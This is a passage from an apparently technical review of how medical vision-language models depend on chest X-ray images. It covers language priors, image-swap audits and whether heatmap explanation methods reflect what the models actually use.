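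When researchers told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. They take this to mean that a model answering as if an image were present draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism, and they made this comparison on only one model. Many benchmark designers find questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, and this method may miss some of these questions.

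### How language priors survive training

Ahmed and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why ordinary training does little to discourage language priors. Training lowers a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, by the amount

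$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference is the information that the image adds. If the answers to a question split evenly between "yes" and "no", and the image always determines the answer, the image adds one bit. If 90% of the answers are "yes" and the image still determines the answer, it adds only 0.47 bits. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the image when the answers are more predictable.

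Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model isn't taught to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples by pairing each training question with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. They trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, this stage and an earlier training stage together cut the mirage rate on unsuitable images from 45–88% to 3–18%.

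After training, the models stopped producing mirages from blank images, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one. These failures will be the hardest to eliminate in a hospital. A model can answer whether a patient has a pneumothorax from any chest X-ray, and there may be nothing in the image to show that it belongs to someone else. The training also made models decline some valid images, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four runs of one model.

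Text in the prompt can also make a model rely less on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter MedGemma by replacing chest X-rays while keeping the question fixed. The answer changed in 20.94% of trials when the prompt left out the radiologist's report and in 4.26% when it included the report. Most replacement X-rays came from the same patient, so the correct answer may often have stayed the same. Still, the drop suggests that a model given a report may answer mostly from it.

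### The objection that the questions are at fault

A high score without images may reveal a flaw in the benchmark without showing what the model does when it has an image. A student who can guess the answers to a reading test from the questions alone may still read the passage when it is there. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim that models never use images, although Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called their Stanford paper "damning" and treated it as evidence against claims of human-level AI. In their benchmark prompts, Asadi and colleagues also told the models that there was an image when there was none, and the multiple-choice prompts required the models to pick an option.

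The B-Clean method deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, then tests the models on the remaining questions with the images included. On three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The drop to 15.4% makes GPT-5.1 look worse at reading images than it is. MicroVQA questions have five options, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be correct on 49% of them. B-Clean would delete those questions even if their wording contained no clues to the answer. It also keeps the questions whose wording led every model to a wrong answer, and a model that still relies partly on the wording will do badly on those. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using B-Clean scores only to compare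 the models used in the cleaning.

Neither the score without images nor the cleaned score resolves the objection, because neither measures how a model responds to a real image when the correct answer changes.

### Testing systems with another patient's X-ray

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, directly tested whether answers depend on the image. They assembled 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a finding is present, and the rest ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. The eight systems are five vision-language models, two text-only controls, and a simple classifier that uses image features from an encoder called RAD-DINO and never receives the question.

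For each question about a finding, the researchers made a same-label swap and an opposite-label swap. They then took the answers that each system had got right on the original X-ray and calculated three rates. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same under the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) subtracts the changes under the first swap from the changes under the second:

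$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 76.1% of its correct answers under the same-label swap and changed the other 23.9%, although the correct answer had stayed the same. Under the opposite-label swap it changed 53.5%, so its SSP is 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6.

A system that always says "yes" never changes its answer, so its UAR is 100, its OFR is 0 and its SSP is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. This holds even on a benchmark where "yes" is nearly always correct. A system that answers by coin toss also scores about 0, because either swap changes about half of its answers. A system that read every image correctly would score 100.

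The UAR and OFR can also be read as accuracy on new patients. If a model has answered a yes-or-no question correctly, the same answer is correct for a replacement X-ray with the same label, and the other answer is correct for one with the opposite label. MedGemma-1.5-4B answered correctly for 76.1% of one set of replacement X-rays and 53.5% of the other. The average is 64.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

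| System | Input | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Balanced accuracy, image needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2* | 66.0* |
| Gemma-4-26B | image and text | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | image and text | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | image and text | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
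| Mistral-Small-4-119B | image and text | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | image and text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

*The classifier answers only the questions about findings.

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the eight systems into three categories. They classed four as using the image because their SSP is reliably above zero. The three that ignore it are the two text-only controls and LLaVA-Med-7B, which received every X-ray but always answered "yes". The researchers call Mistral-Small-4-119B unstable because it changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Each system fell into the same category on 1,380 questions about X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital.

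The results for LLaVA-Med and Mistral may not apply to every copy of those models. The researchers ran a converted version of LLaVA-Med and a compressed version of Mistral, and they did not compare either with its original software.

The audit shows that the objection holds for some models. Qwen3-VL-32B's answers tended to follow the patient's actual condition when it had an X-ray, even though it still gave 64.3% of its originally correct answers with no image. LLaVA-Med, by contrast, behaved as the Stanford study had suggested a model might, and its benchmark accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

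The audit also shows that replacing the image with something meaningless can be misleading. When the researchers showed the three VLMs that use the image a square of noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer the models gave to a question about a finding was "no". Their accuracy therefore depended only on how many of the questions had "no" as the correct answer. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer and responded that the photograph did not show a chest.

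The threshold for counting as using the image is low. The four systems that met it still kept between 40% and 52% of their initially correct answers when the correct answer had reversed. Results varied by disease: all four changed at least two-thirds of these answers for pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three changed fewer than 6% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

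A positive SSP also does not show that a system used the right part of the image. The researchers matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding in question, so other diseases, medical devices and the angle of the X-ray could differ. A system that detected pneumothorax from chest drains would change its answer whenever the swap removed the drain, so it could get a high SSP.

### Accuracy beside a text-only control

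MedGemma-27B-text, the better of the two controls, scored 55.3% on the full question set without the X-rays, excluding 251 questions it declined to answer. Two of the VLMs that were given the X-rays, LLaVA-Med and Mistral, scored lower. Counting the declined questions as wrong lowers the control's score to 49.8%, which is still above both VLMs but below the 52.0% for answering "no" to every question.

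Its score depended heavily on the questions. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. It scored 91.8%, higher than any of the VLMs that use the image. It had a strong language prior towards "yes", which it gave as the answer to 92.6% of the questions about findings.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" with the accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no":

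$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct yes answers}}{\text{all yes questions}} + \frac{\text{correct no answers}}{\text{all no questions}}\right)$$

A system that always says "yes" gets every question whose correct answer is "yes" right and every question whose correct answer is "no" wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however many questions of each kind there are. On the questions about findings, LLaVA-Med's ordinary accuracy was 59.7% and its balanced accuracy was 50.0%.

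Lotfinia and colleagues compared the systems on the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the X-ray. Gemma-4-26B had the best balanced accuracy of the VLMs, 10.4 percentage points above the control on the questions both had answered. Qwen3-VL-32B was 7.7 points above the control and MedGemma-1.5-4B was 4.6. These advantages are real but small for systems meant to read images. The RAD-DINO classifier, which cannot process questions, did better than all the VLMs.

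### Hiding the evidence

For 452 of the audit's questions, a radiologist had marked the region of the image that showed the finding. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out that region, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma-4-26B 29.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 17.5%. A black rectangle can also change answers simply because it looks odd, so the researchers tried placing one of the same size over a comparable part of the chest. MedGemma then changed 15.3% of its correct answers. The marked region therefore mattered to MedGemma's answers, but perhaps half of the effect came from the rectangle itself rather than from hiding the finding.

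The RAD-DINO classifier, which had the highest SSP, changed only 6.3% of its correct answers when the researchers hid the region the radiologist had marked. Its answers tracked the disease well but depended little on that region. They could have been based on signs elsewhere in the chest, or on devices and other clues that tend to accompany the disease. A region highlighted by a heatmap may raise the same doubt, since a heatmap also assigns importance to parts of an image.

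An unchanged answer after the marked region is covered doesn't prove that a system ignored that evidence, because radiologists often keep their answers too. On 100 X-rays with a finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of correct answers when a rectangle covered the marked region, and another changed only 13.3%. The researchers had asked them to judge from whatever was still visible, and some diseases affect much of the lung. The marks were also imprecise. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

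The systems' confidence did not show which answers depended on the marked region. MedGemma-1.5-4B gave an average probability of 95.0% to the correct answers that changed when the region disappeared and 99.7% to those that did not. The other systems that use the image showed the same pattern. This is partly expected, since a less certain answer is easier to change. But it means a doctor cannot treat high confidence as a sign that the system relied on the relevant part of the X-ray.

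Two radiologists also did better than the systems on a set of 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Some of the gap may come from resolution, because the radiologists saw each X-ray at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224. The systems that use the image reported a finding in 40–49% of the X-rays without one.

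Such a comparison can easily go wrong. In a second set of 80 X-rays, every image had the finding, so LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

### Questions that need the image

Better question sets can remove many of the clues in their wording. Butsanets and colleagues built RadImageNet-VQA from CT and MRI scans that experts had already labelled, and wrote the questions from templates instead of using a language model. They asked about both present and absent diseases. In multiple-choice questions about disease, the wrong options were diseases of the same body part, so that recognising a knee would not be enough to rule them out. They also included "no pathology seen" as an option in each of these questions.

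Without the images, accuracy fell to about 25% on multiple-choice questions, which is chance level, and to between 2% and 10% on open questions. Many of the correct multiple-choice answers came from models that chose "no pathology seen" by default, which is correct for normal scans. The low scores are good evidence that the models could not work out the answers from the wording of the questions alone.

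The evidence does not rule out every shortcut in RadImageNet-VQA. Butsanets and colleagues tested existing models without the images, while Asadi and colleagues exposed the patterns in ReXVQA by training a model on its text. Training a text-only model on RadImageNet-VQA would be a harder test because the model could learn which diseases are common in each part of the body.

A system that always gives the same answer can still score well on one type of question in the set, which asks whether a scan is abnormal. Of the 1,000 test images, 71.9% are abnormal, so a system that called every scan abnormal would score higher on this question than 11 of the 12 models that Butsanets and colleagues tested. Measuring balanced accuracy would expose such a system, as would swapping normal and abnormal scans.

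### What a test of the system leaves unknown about one patient

Image swaps can show that a system's answers tend to follow the condition of the patient in the image. They can also expose flaws in a system like LLaVA-Med before a hospital buys it. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that the test takes a few thousand extra queries per system. They tested only models with publicly available weights, but the swaps would work equally well on a closed commercial product. The result applies only to the version and instructions tested, so a hospital would need to repeat the swaps after an update.

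The rates describe many patients, but a doctor has to deal with one. Suppose a system with a good SSP answers "yes" for the patient with the chest drain. The doctor could ask the same question about an X-ray known to show no pneumothorax. If the system answered "no", a difference between the images must have caused the change, but that difference could have been the drain. If it answered "yes" again, the doctor would have reason to distrust the first answer, although the system might have misread only the second X-ray.

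Covering the lung edge on the patient's own X-ray would be more informative. If the model still answered "yes", the drain would become a more likely explanation, though other signs of pneumothorax might remain visible. But someone would first have to find the lung edge, which was what the doctor wanted help with.

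## Heatmaps as explanations of an answer

A heatmap is an overlay that colours each part of an image by its supposed importance to the answer, usually with warm colours for high importance. If a system answers "yes, there is a pneumothorax" and the overlay highlights the edge of the lung, a doctor will probably conclude that the system relied on that edge. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the software calculated the colours, and very different calculations produce similar overlays.

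### How the software computes a heatmap

The simplest method displays raw attention, the weights that a model uses when it mixes information between positions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heatmaps from several medical VLMs, including MedGemma. Its language model receives the X-ray as 256 vectors in a 16 by 16 grid. For each square $i$ of that grid, they averaged the attention weights from the last position in the question:

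$$H_i = \frac{1}{|L|\,N_h}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{h=1}^{N_h} A^{(l,h)}_{\text{last},\,i}$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}_{\text{last},\,i}$ is the weight that the last position gives to square $i$ in layer $l$, $h$ indexes the $N_h$ attention operations that run in parallel in each layer, and $L$ is the set of layers in the average, layers 10 to 20 of 34.

Raw attention ignores the route that information takes through earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to include it by multiplying the layers together:

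$$R = \tilde{A}^{(N)}\,\tilde{A}^{(N-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

$A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the parallel operations, and $N$ is the number of layers. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each vector that passes through a layer unchanged. The row of $R$ for the last position gives the heatmap. If that position gets half of its information from a word, and that word got 40% of its information from a patch of lung, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the patch's score (leaving out the identity terms). Rollout still treats attention as a flow of identical material, ignoring what the vectors contain and the other calculations in each layer.

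Grad-CAM uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a score would change if one number inside the model changed slightly. Let $s$ be the score to be explained, such as the score for "yes", and let $F_{k,i}$ be the activity of feature $k$ at position $i$ in a late layer of the image network, which has $n$ positions. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{k,i}}, \qquad H_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k F_{k,i}\right)$$

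The weight $\alpha_k$ is large if feature $k$ raises the score. A position gets a high value if many such features are active there, and the maximum removes positions that lower the score.

Integrated gradients works on the pixels themselves. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, fades in the real image $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$H_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

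The values for all pixels add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, the difference between the scores for the two images. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a value of zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. This is a problem for chest X-rays because the air in a pneumothorax looks dark, so the map will give it small values even if the model used it.

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides random parts of the image many times over and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores:

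$$H_i = \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(x \odot M_j)\, M_{j,i}$$

$M_j$ is the $j$-th of $N$ masks, with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. The masked image is $x \odot M_j$, and $p$ is the average share of the image left visible. A pixel scores high if the answer's score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Patch occlusion is more systematic because the tester hides one square at a time and records how far the score falls.

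| Method | Access needed | Work per map |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | attention weights | one run |
| Attention rollout | attention weights in every layer | one run |
| Grad-CAM | internal activity and gradients | one run forwards, one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | gradients at the pixels | one run each way for every step of the fade |
| RISE | scores of the answers | one run per mask, often hundreds |
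| Patch occlusion | scores of the answers | one run per square, 256 on a 16 by 16 grid |

A hospital that buys a closed product can usually apply only the masking methods. If the product returns text without probabilities, masking shows only whether the answer changed.

### Why generated answers are harder to map

Researchers developed several of these methods for classifiers, which calculate one score for each disease. A VLM generates a sequence of tokens, so the tester has to decide what to explain. In "There is a small pneumothorax on the right", the words "pneumothorax" and "right" may depend on different parts of the X-ray, while "there is a" depends mostly on grammar. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can use the margin, which is the score for the given answer minus the score for the other one. For a longer answer, testers usually use the probability of the whole text, which combines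 all the words into one score.

In a VLM, a map of raw attention can also miss the image region that informed the answer. The word "pneumothorax" in the question can collect information about the lung edge from the image in one layer, and the last position can take it from that word in a later layer. A map of the last position's attention would then show no heat on the lung edge or anything else of interest. If the answer comes from a language prior, no image region explains it, but the overlay will still highlight one because the software normally rescales the values so that the highest is red.

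Heatmaps also depend on the image network. In many convolutional classifiers, the features stay in a spatial grid until a final step averages them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, note that in such a network the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, is an exact rearrangement of the class score. They compared a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, with a vision transformer, the type of image network most VLMs use. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

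### Pointing to the right place

Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines is the oldest way to test them on chest X-rays. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, scored seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than that of radiologists, and the gap was largest for small or oddly shaped findings. It did badly even on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, which the classifier recognised with an AUC of 0.969. The hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the method or the model caused such misses. The map may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model recognises the device from something else in the image.

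Mall and colleagues report much better localisation for Harrison.Rad 1.5, a generative model. Their software offers five kinds of map, including Grad-CAM, attention rollout and a map for any single word of the answer. They report that the maps change with the question, so asking about a pneumothorax highlights different parts of the same X-ray than asking about rib fractures. They offer several methods because each fails differently, and they argue that agreement between maps deserves more trust than any single map.

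They also warn readers not to treat the maps as "a direct delineation of pathology". A map shows the regions that received attention while the model formed its answer, not the boundary of a disease. They therefore reject measures of exact overlap and count a hit when the highlighted region falls within the reference region.

| Dataset | Correct answers | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| FracAtlas (bone fractures) | 90.2% | 78.7% |
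| MS-CXR (chest X-rays) | 61.2% | 90.2% |

Mall and colleagues see the chest result as evidence of genuine grounding, because the heatmap was usually in the right place even when the answer was wrong. They compare the model in these cases to a radiologist who looks at an abnormality but misjudges it.

On MS-CXR, 38.8% of answers were wrong but only 9.8% of maps were misplaced, so at least 29.0% of cases, or about three-quarters of the wrong answers, combined a wrong answer with a well-placed map. A doctor who took a well-placed map as a sign that the answer was right would often be misled. On FracAtlas, at least 11.5% of cases had a correct answer and a map that missed the fracture.

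Mall and colleagues also do not report how often a map would hit by chance. A hit rate depends on the size and position of the reference regions. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at one hospital, and hit thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lung, 5.3% of the time at another. The heart is large and near the middle of the image, so a map that always highlighted that area would score well on it even with no connection to the answer. Scoring the same maps against boxes moved to the wrong place would have shown how much of the 90.2% was due to chance.

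A high hit rate is useful to a doctor who only wants a suggestion about where to look, but establishing that heatmaps show why the system gave an answer requires a different kind of test.

### How a heatmap and an occlusion map can disagree

Suppose software divides the X-ray of the patient with the chest drain into nine squares. The lung edge is at the top left. The drain enters at the bottom left, and its tubing runs along the bottom. The system answers "yes" with a margin of 1.2. In the invented figures below, each cell gives the square's share of the attention, then how much the margin falls when a grey patch covers that square.

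| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30%, 0.2 (lung edge) | 10%, 0.0 | 3%, −0.1 |
| Middle | 20%, 0.3 | 14%, −0.2 | 5%, 0.1 |
| Bottom | 9%, 1.6 (drain) | 7%, 0.9 (tubing) | 2%, 0.4 (tubing) |

Covering the drain with the patch lowers the margin from 1.2 to −0.4 and changes the answer from "yes" to "no", while covering the lung edge lowers it only to 1.0 and leaves the answer unchanged. The attention map is nevertheless hottest on the lung edge, where a radiologist would want it, so it looks plausible but doesn't show that the answer came from the drain.

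Spearman's correlation, written $\rho$, measures how well the two maps agree. It compares the rank of each square in one map with its rank in the other:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between square $i$'s two ranks, and $n$ is the number of squares. A value of 1 means both maps put the squares in the same order, −1 means opposite orders, and values near 0 mean the two orders are barely related. The lung edge ranks first for attention and fifth for occlusion, so it adds $4^2 = 16$ to the sum. The squared differences for all nine squares add up to 134, which gives $\rho = 1 - 804/720 = -0.12$.

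### The causal audit of medical VLMs

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran this comparison on real models, along with two tests against radiologists' marks. They tested the original MedGemma-4B and two versions they had fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently. They used LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains only small additions to a model's layers. Fine-tuning changed layers 15 to 19 in the targeted version and all 34 layers in the full version. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialise in chest X-rays, and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Two chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet with Grad-CAM maps, served as controls that should pass the tests.

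The first test used 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan took the tenth of each attention map with the highest values and measured its overlap with the true box, then with boxes in wrong places. For the original MedGemma, the overlap was 0.037 with the true box, 0.042 with a shifted box, 0.048 with a random box of another size and 0.052 with a random box far away. The difference between 0.037 and 0.042 is within the margin of error, so it does not show that the attention avoids disease. But maps that located the findings would have overlapped clearly more with the true box, and these did not, whichever group of layers the researchers used.

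For the second test they used 643 samples from Saporta and colleagues' dataset, which has exact outlines of ten kinds of finding. They measured how often the peak of the map fell inside the outline, what share of the total heat was inside it, and how well the heat separated the pixels inside from those outside. No method put more than 22% of its heat inside the outlines for any VLM. Fine-tuning improved the raw attention maps considerably. The peak was inside the outline in 7.2% of samples for the original MedGemma and 42.9% for the fully fine-tuned one. Qwen3-VL's peak was never inside the outline.

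The third test was patch occlusion. The researchers covered each of the 256 squares in turn with a uniform grey patch, ran the model again and recorded the change in the margin:

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{covered}}$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the row and column of the covered square. They then compared the resulting map with the attention map on PadChest. Qwen3-VL used too much memory on the full grid, so they tested it on 8 by 8 squares.

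| Model | $\rho$, attention and occlusion | Occlusion effect inside the true box | Attention inside the true box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, targeted LoRA | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full LoRA | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

For MedGemma, the occlusion effect was more concentrated in the radiologists' boxes than the attention was, so the model relied on the marked finding somewhat more than its heatmap suggested. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, with attention much more concentrated in the boxes than the occlusion effect was. This pattern is more dangerous because the heatmaps would have given a doctor too much confidence in the answers.

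LLaVA-RAD is the only model in the table with a positive correlation. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that this does not count in favor of its heatmaps, because the model hardly uses the X-ray. When it received only the text, 99.1% of its answers stayed the same, so the correlation compares attention with a causal signal close to zero.

The relevant attention weights are not available for CheXagent, so Sadanandan and Behzadan could test only its answers. They covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, it was 0.568 with a grey patch and 0.692 with a blur. CheXagent's answers therefore clearly depended on the marked evidence in VinDr-CXR, but perhaps not at all in PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model matches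 the annotation style of VinDr-CXR, but they did not test this.

A correlation of −0.1 on 256 squares is so weak that the two maps are nearly unrelated, and on VinDr-CXR the MedGemma versions had slightly positive values, between +0.053 and +0.061. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that attention fails to show which parts of the image affect the answer, but not that it systematically points away from them.

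Rollout, integrated gradients and a method combining gradients with attention did no better. Their correlations for the MedGemma versions were all between −0.18 and −0.28 when the researchers counted any change in the margin, up or down. These methods draw on different signals, yet all correlated negatively, which weakens the advice from Mall and colleagues to trust maps that agree.

### Whether the classifiers did better

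Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the fault lies with the heatmaps rather than the tests, because the two classifiers passed "the same protocol". Their results only partly support this. In the maps from the DenseNet, the control, 0.209 of the heat fell inside the radiologists' outlines. This was slightly less than the 0.214 for the best VLM maps, the raw attention of the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, a model that had supposedly failed.

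The contrast might still hold if the DenseNet's maps beat chance by more. To check this, the researchers also scored the maps against shuffled outlines and took the difference. They state that both classifiers have larger differences than the VLMs, but the figures do not support this for the DenseNet. The peak of its maps was inside the true outline 12.5 percentage points more often than inside a shuffled one, and its score for separating pixels was 0.074 higher. For the targeted version of MedGemma, maps that combined gradients with attention had differences of 17.1 points and 0.103. The classifiers' differences were statistically significant on every measure, but significance with 643 samples is weak evidence of a large difference, and the best MedGemma maps also beat chance for eight of the ten findings.

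Another test added pixels to an image in order of their heat and measured how quickly the score rose. The DenseNet, which served as the control, beat a random order by only 0.024, a very low standard for comparison. None of the VLMs differed from the random order by more than that in either direction.

A more serious gap is that Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report the correlation between heatmap and occlusion map for either classifier, even though patch occlusion is the audit's main causal test. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a good heatmap would have passed. The occlusion maps may be so noisy that every heatmap would disagree with them, and the RISE result makes this more plausible. RISE also measures how the answer changes when parts of the image are hidden, yet its correlation with patch occlusion was only about 0.01. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond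 to random masking, so RISE produces nearly uniform maps. That may be right, but the two causal methods still produced nearly uncorrelated maps for the same answers.

The audit's best-supported claim is the narrower one that nobody should infer from these maps what a VLM relied on. The claim that classifiers do not have this problem is much less certain.

### What grey patches can miss

Patch occlusion hides one square at a time, so it can miss evidence when another square supports the same answer. Suppose a system answers "yes" if it detects either the lung edge or the drain. Covering one leaves the other visible, so the answer doesn't change and both get a score of zero, even though the answer depends only on them. A lung edge that runs through six squares has a similar problem, since covering one square leaves the other five visible. A sign much smaller than a square may also be hard to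 separate from its surroundings.

Like the black rectangles that Lotfinia and colleagues used, a grey patch adds a new object to the picture. On a dark area of trapped air, it could pass for lung tissue or a patch of pneumonia. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and got no positive correlation with any of them, so the colour probably did not cause their result. Changing the fill does not help with evidence that appears twice.

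In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test that avoids some of these problems. They took yes-or-no questions that a model had answered correctly and used an image editor to replace the finding with normal-looking tissue. They kept a case only if this edit flipped the answer and an edit to the rest of the X-ray did not. In the remaining cases, the answer demonstrably depended on the region containing the finding, so a faithful heatmap should highlight that region.

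None of the 11 existing methods reliably highlighted the marked region across six open VLMs. Xiong and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted and marked regions divided by the total area they cover together. On one of the three datasets, Grad-CAM reached 34.5% and attention rollout 2.7%. One method that combined gradients with attention scored 39.2%, but only because it highlighted so much of the image that it covered 99.9% of the marked area. Ordinary occlusion scored 22.2%. About 60% of what it highlighted was inside the marked region, but it found only 37% of that region, as one would expect if each small part mattered little by itself.

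These results are better evidence against heatmaps than the correlations in the audit, because they don't depend on grey patches. But they come from an unusual minority of cases. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the questions passed the filter.

### Methods that claim better maps

Xiong and colleagues propose hiding whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. Their method, MedFocus, locates 11 structures, such as the heart and each lung, blanks out each one or a sensible combination, and adds up the loss in probability over the words of the original answer:

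$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\!\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $x$ is the original X-ray and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the X-ray without structure $c$. The probabilities also depend on the question and the earlier tokens. The structure with the largest $\Delta_c$ is the explanation, so the doctor gets its name as well as its location. Blanking out a structure should detect a sign that spans several squares, but it would still miss evidence that also appears in a second structure, unless the chosen combinations include both.

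Averaged over the three datasets, MedFocus had an overlap of 37.9%, compared with 25.8% for occlusion tuned by Xiong and colleagues. The advantage was greatest on the dataset that supplied the list of structures, where MedFocus scored 54.3%. On VinDr-CXR, MedFocus had an overlap of 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for untuned occlusion. An explanation that names the left lung is too coarse to distinguish a lung edge from a drain on the same side.

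Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, take a different approach and use the radiology report to shape the map. Their method adds together four maps:

$$A = 0.5\,G + 0.2\,F + \lambda\,(C \odot G) + 0.2\,(M \odot G)$$

$G$ is a map of gradients and $F$ is a weighted sum of attention across layers. $C$ gives more weight to places where attention is steady from layer to layer, and $\lambda$ sets how much $C$ counts. $M$ increases the heat in places that the report mentions, such as the left lower lung.

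This makes the map more plausible but can make it less faithful. Imran and colleagues give the example of a model whose raw map highlights the middle of the chest while the report describes an opacity in the left lower lung. MATEX shifts the heat towards the lung, which they present as an improvement. But if the model did rely on the middle of the chest, the shift removes the doctor's only sign of it. Their printed coordinates also place the "right apex" in the right half of the picture, whereas a chest X-ray conventionally shows the patient's right lung on the left. Unless their horizontal axis runs the other way, the method would push the heat towards the wrong lung.

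Imran and colleagues tested MATEX on explaining how well an X-ray matched a phrase according to CLIP, a general model that scores the similarity of images and text, rather than on explaining generated answers. MATEX did slightly better than an earlier method, M2IB, on how little confidence fell after masking (0.51 against 0.55) and on how often it rose (47.55% against 45.92%), but slightly worse when they retrained the model without the highlighted pixels (37.9% against 38.7%). The first measure is hard to interpret because they describe it as the loss of confidence after masking the most highlighted pixels and count a small loss as good, although a small loss would normally mean that those pixels mattered little. They list localisation accuracy as a measure but report no figure for it.

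### Heatmaps as a warning of errors

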